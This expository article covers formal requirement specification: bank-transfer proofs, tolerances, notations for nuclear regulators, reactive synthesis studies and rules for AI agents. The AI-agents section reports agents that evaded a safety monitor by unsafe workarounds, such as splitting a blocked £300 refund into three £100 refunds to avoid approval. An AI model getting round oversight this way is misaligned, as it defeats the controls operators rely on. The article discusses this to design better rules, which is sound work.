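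The main property is that transfers neither create nor destroy money. If $B(a)$ is the balance of account $a$ before a transfer and $B'(a)$ is its balance afterwards, then

$$\sum_a B'(a) = \sum_a B(a).$$

To prove this, ChatGPT used the fact that a transfer of amount $f$ changes one balance by $-f$ and another by $+f$, which cancel. During the proof, it also flagged that Farchi's original formula added up the accounts instead of their balances. Farchi later added scheduled transfers, and the program grew from 106 to 265 lines. The proof still applied, because a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer when it falls due.

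The proof has a gap because it assumes that the source and destination are different accounts, while the specification allows a transfer from an account to itself. Suppose an account holds 100 and somebody transfers 30 from it to itself. A program that calculates both new balances from the old one gets 70 and 130, and if it stores the 130 last, the account wrongly gains 30. Farchi's program compares the total before and after each transfer, so it would detect this error if it occurred during a test.

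ChatGPT also translated the specification into Z, an established formal notation. Its first version left out the rule that customers can transfer money only from their own accounts. Farchi noticed this and restored the rule. The proof could not have revealed the problem, because transferring money from someone else's account leaves the total unchanged.

Farchi acknowledges that one person wrote the specification and judged the results, that there was no comparison, and that nobody proved that the program follows the specification. When specifications grew beyond a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped whole sections without warning. The property was also unusually easy to state, prove and check. A banker would probably care more about what happens when a scheduled rent payment is due and the account doesn't have enough money. In Farchi's specification, the transfer doesn't happen. Farchi considered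 a rule that the money must be there in time, but left it for later.

### Exact rules where a tolerance was needed

Several requirements from these projects are precise but still allow behaviour that an expert would reject. The table takes each one on its own.

| Requirement | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The service vehicle and the old rocket stage are never at the same position (robotic arm) | They collide with their centres 2 m apart |
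| The battery level is always above zero (rover) | The rover is stranded with 1% left |
| A bolus is at most 30 units and comes at least an hour after the previous one (insulin pump) | The user orders 30 units when only 15 are left |
| A transfer leaves the total amount of money unchanged (bank) | A thief empties somebody else's account |

The requirement for the robotic arm can hardly ever fail as written, because two measured positions are almost never exactly equal. It needs a minimum distance, like the gap $\Delta$ in Seshia's formula for the automatic brake. An engineer who knew the size of the vehicle could quickly supply this distance.

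The engine requirements allow for imperfect behaviour by using the symbols $E$, $e$ and $R$ for tolerances, but somebody still has to choose their values. The English requirements likewise refer to "predefined, acceptable limits" without giving them.

The many numbers in the pump's requirements limit what the user may tell the pump to deliver, but not how inaccurate the pump may be. The pump delivers insulin in doses of 0.1 units. At the highest continuous rate of 6 units an hour, it has to deliver one every minute, and under the rule that the pair added, a single missed dose is a violation. Real pumps will occasionally miss one, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable. A simple count isn't enough, because one missed dose in an hour is 1.7% of the insulin at the highest rate but 17% for a user who needs only 0.6 units an hour. A doctor could say whether the percentage, the total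 amount or the length of the interruption matters most.

The project on the robot that helps people dress went further than any of these because an expert supplied a required probability for detecting collisions.

### Readers who have to be convinced

In nuclear power, a specification also has to convince the safety authority. *A Study on User-Friendly Formal Specification Languages for Requirements Formalization* (Pang, Pakonen and colleagues, 2016) points out that most people involved in the industry don't know any formal notation. The researchers, mostly from Aalto University and the Finnish research centre VTT, therefore looked for notations that plant engineers and authorities could read.

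Their study is a review of earlier work. No plant engineers wrote specifications for it, so it provides no evidence about training, time or defects. Its most practical observation concerns timing diagrams, which engineers already use. One diagram in the review requires that if a process has been idle for ten seconds, an alarm follows within one more second. In STL this is

$$G\,(G_{[0,10]}\ \text{idle} \rightarrow F_{[10,11]}\ \text{alarm}).$$

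An engineer can read the ten seconds and the one second directly from the drawing, without working out why the second interval starts at 10.

Most of the graphical notations in the review originally had supporting software, but Pang and colleagues doubted that much of it was still available. Missing software is a serious obstacle for a plant that may run for decades, because its operators will need to read and change the specification long after a research project has ended.

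The review also covers a system that animated a formal specification of a water-level monitor so that developers could judge whether the behaviour was right. But they had to add details to make the scenes understandable, and unsuitable details could mislead them. Scenes that were each correct could also add up to incorrect behaviour overall. The same caution applies when a brake engineer approves a formula after looking at a few traces.

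### One growing specification or several small ones

Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed university students for a semester as they wrote specifications and ran the resulting controllers. According to Martins, the researchers collected more than 500 versions of over 80 specifications. Reactive synthesis clearly helped with some tasks, but students wrote requirements that no controller could meet, waited a long time for results, and knew too little about how the synthesis tool worked.

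Another problem was that a controller can sometimes satisfy its specification by making an assumption false. Suppose an automatic brake has to guarantee that the car stops for pedestrians, but only while the car behind keeps a safe distance. The controller could brake sharply for no reason, making it impossible for the driver behind to keep that distance. It would then satisfy the specification even if it failed to stop for pedestrians.

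Chechik and colleagues report that Maoz, Jan Oliver Ringert and Dor Ma'ayan then tried two ways of organising the work. In incremental development, people extend one specification step by step. In modular development, they divide the system into parts and specify each separately. For a car, people using the incremental method might first specify braking for pedestrians and then add the driver's override. With the modular method, they would write a separate specification for each.

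The researchers analysed the participants' messages and their use of the software, and independent experts reviewed the final specifications. With the modular method, planning was easier, debugging and synthesis were faster, and fewer specifications were impossible to meet. But participants found the incremental method more natural, and its specifications were easier to validate along the way.

The published summary gives no figures, so the differences may be small. If they hold up, the incremental method suits domain experts better, because a brake engineer can watch the whole controller after each addition and object to it. The modular method suits specialists, who spend more time on conflicts and debugging. Unlike the pump, engine and banking projects, this study compared two methods, but both involved formal specification, so the comparison can't show whether formal specification is worth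 the effort.

### Rules for AI agents

Companies now use AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions, in software engineering, healthcare, customer service and driving. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the survey of ways to specify and verify them, gives an example of a rule that an agent might need: it must confirm a user's identity before it accesses data. As a formula, this is

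$$\neg\text{access}\ W\ \text{authenticated}.$$

The managers of a call centre or a hospital ward know which rules matter. Farchi says that few engineers can write or even read formal specifications, so a specialist is unlikely to help with every deployment. Automatic translation is not yet a safe substitute. The survey cites a benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 25 to 34% of descriptions into a formal planning language.

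A correct rule about single actions may not be enough either. In one study of agents that handle transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly.

For example, suppose an agent needs a manager's approval for any refund over £100. If a monitor blocks a refund of £300, the agent can issue three refunds of £100. The rule should have limited the total:

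$$G\,(\text{total refunded without approval} \le 100) \quad \text{for each order}.$$

A customer service manager has probably seen human staff do the same thing and would think of it sooner than a logician.

The survey measures success by the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. An agent that refuses every task scores zero, and so does one that completes every task by breaking the rules, though the second may do far more harm. The figure is useful, but an operator would also need a separate limit on violations. Few researchers have worked on such limits, and only one of the 38 studies in the survey mainly uses probabilistic methods. The survey also rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, including some that rest on a single study.

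### When a limit turns out to be wrong

It is hard to find published accounts of engineers changing a limit because a system in operation had shown it to be wrong. In the insulin pump project, every change Martins lists arose while the pair were writing the formal version. The clearest example from testing is the proposal to add a distance limit to the simulated car's rule about red lights.

Farrell and colleagues turned the robotic arm's requirements into monitors, programs that read the messages between parts of the robot's software and report any that break a requirement. The monitors ran in simulation and on the physical arm, and could detect violations. When they report one, a person has to decide whether the arm or the requirement is wrong.

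Engineers who monitor only the requirement will miss the most dangerous kind of wrong limit. The table shows what they could conclude from testing the automatic brake on a track with a dummy pedestrian.

| Brake command | The car stops in time | The car hits the dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1.1 s | The test gives no reason to change the deadline | The deadline is too long for these conditions, or an assumption is false |
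| After 1.1 s | The deadline may be stricter than necessary here | The car broke the requirement and needs repair |

A monitor for the braking requirement reports only the tests in which the command came later than 1.1 seconds. Suppose the road is wet and the car slows at 4 m/s². If the command comes at 0.8 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h hits the dummy at about 23 km/h, and the monitor reports nothing. To find out that the deadline is wrong, engineers also have to record whether the car hit anything.

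They could then shorten the deadline to 0.4 seconds on wet roads, or keep it at 1.1 seconds and limit the car to 42 km/h in the rain. The calculation is the same for everyone, but people who know detectors and drivers have to make the choice.

After that, someone has to make the change everywhere it applies. FRET helps by letting writers record the reason for each requirement and link a general "parent" requirement to more detailed "children". But as *FRETting about Requirements* explains, a child does not inherit definitions from its parent. In the engine project, three children of the first requirement about sensor faults repeat the same condition for when the controller must respond. Anyone changing that condition has to edit all three, and if they miss one, the controller will have to meet both the old condition and the new one.
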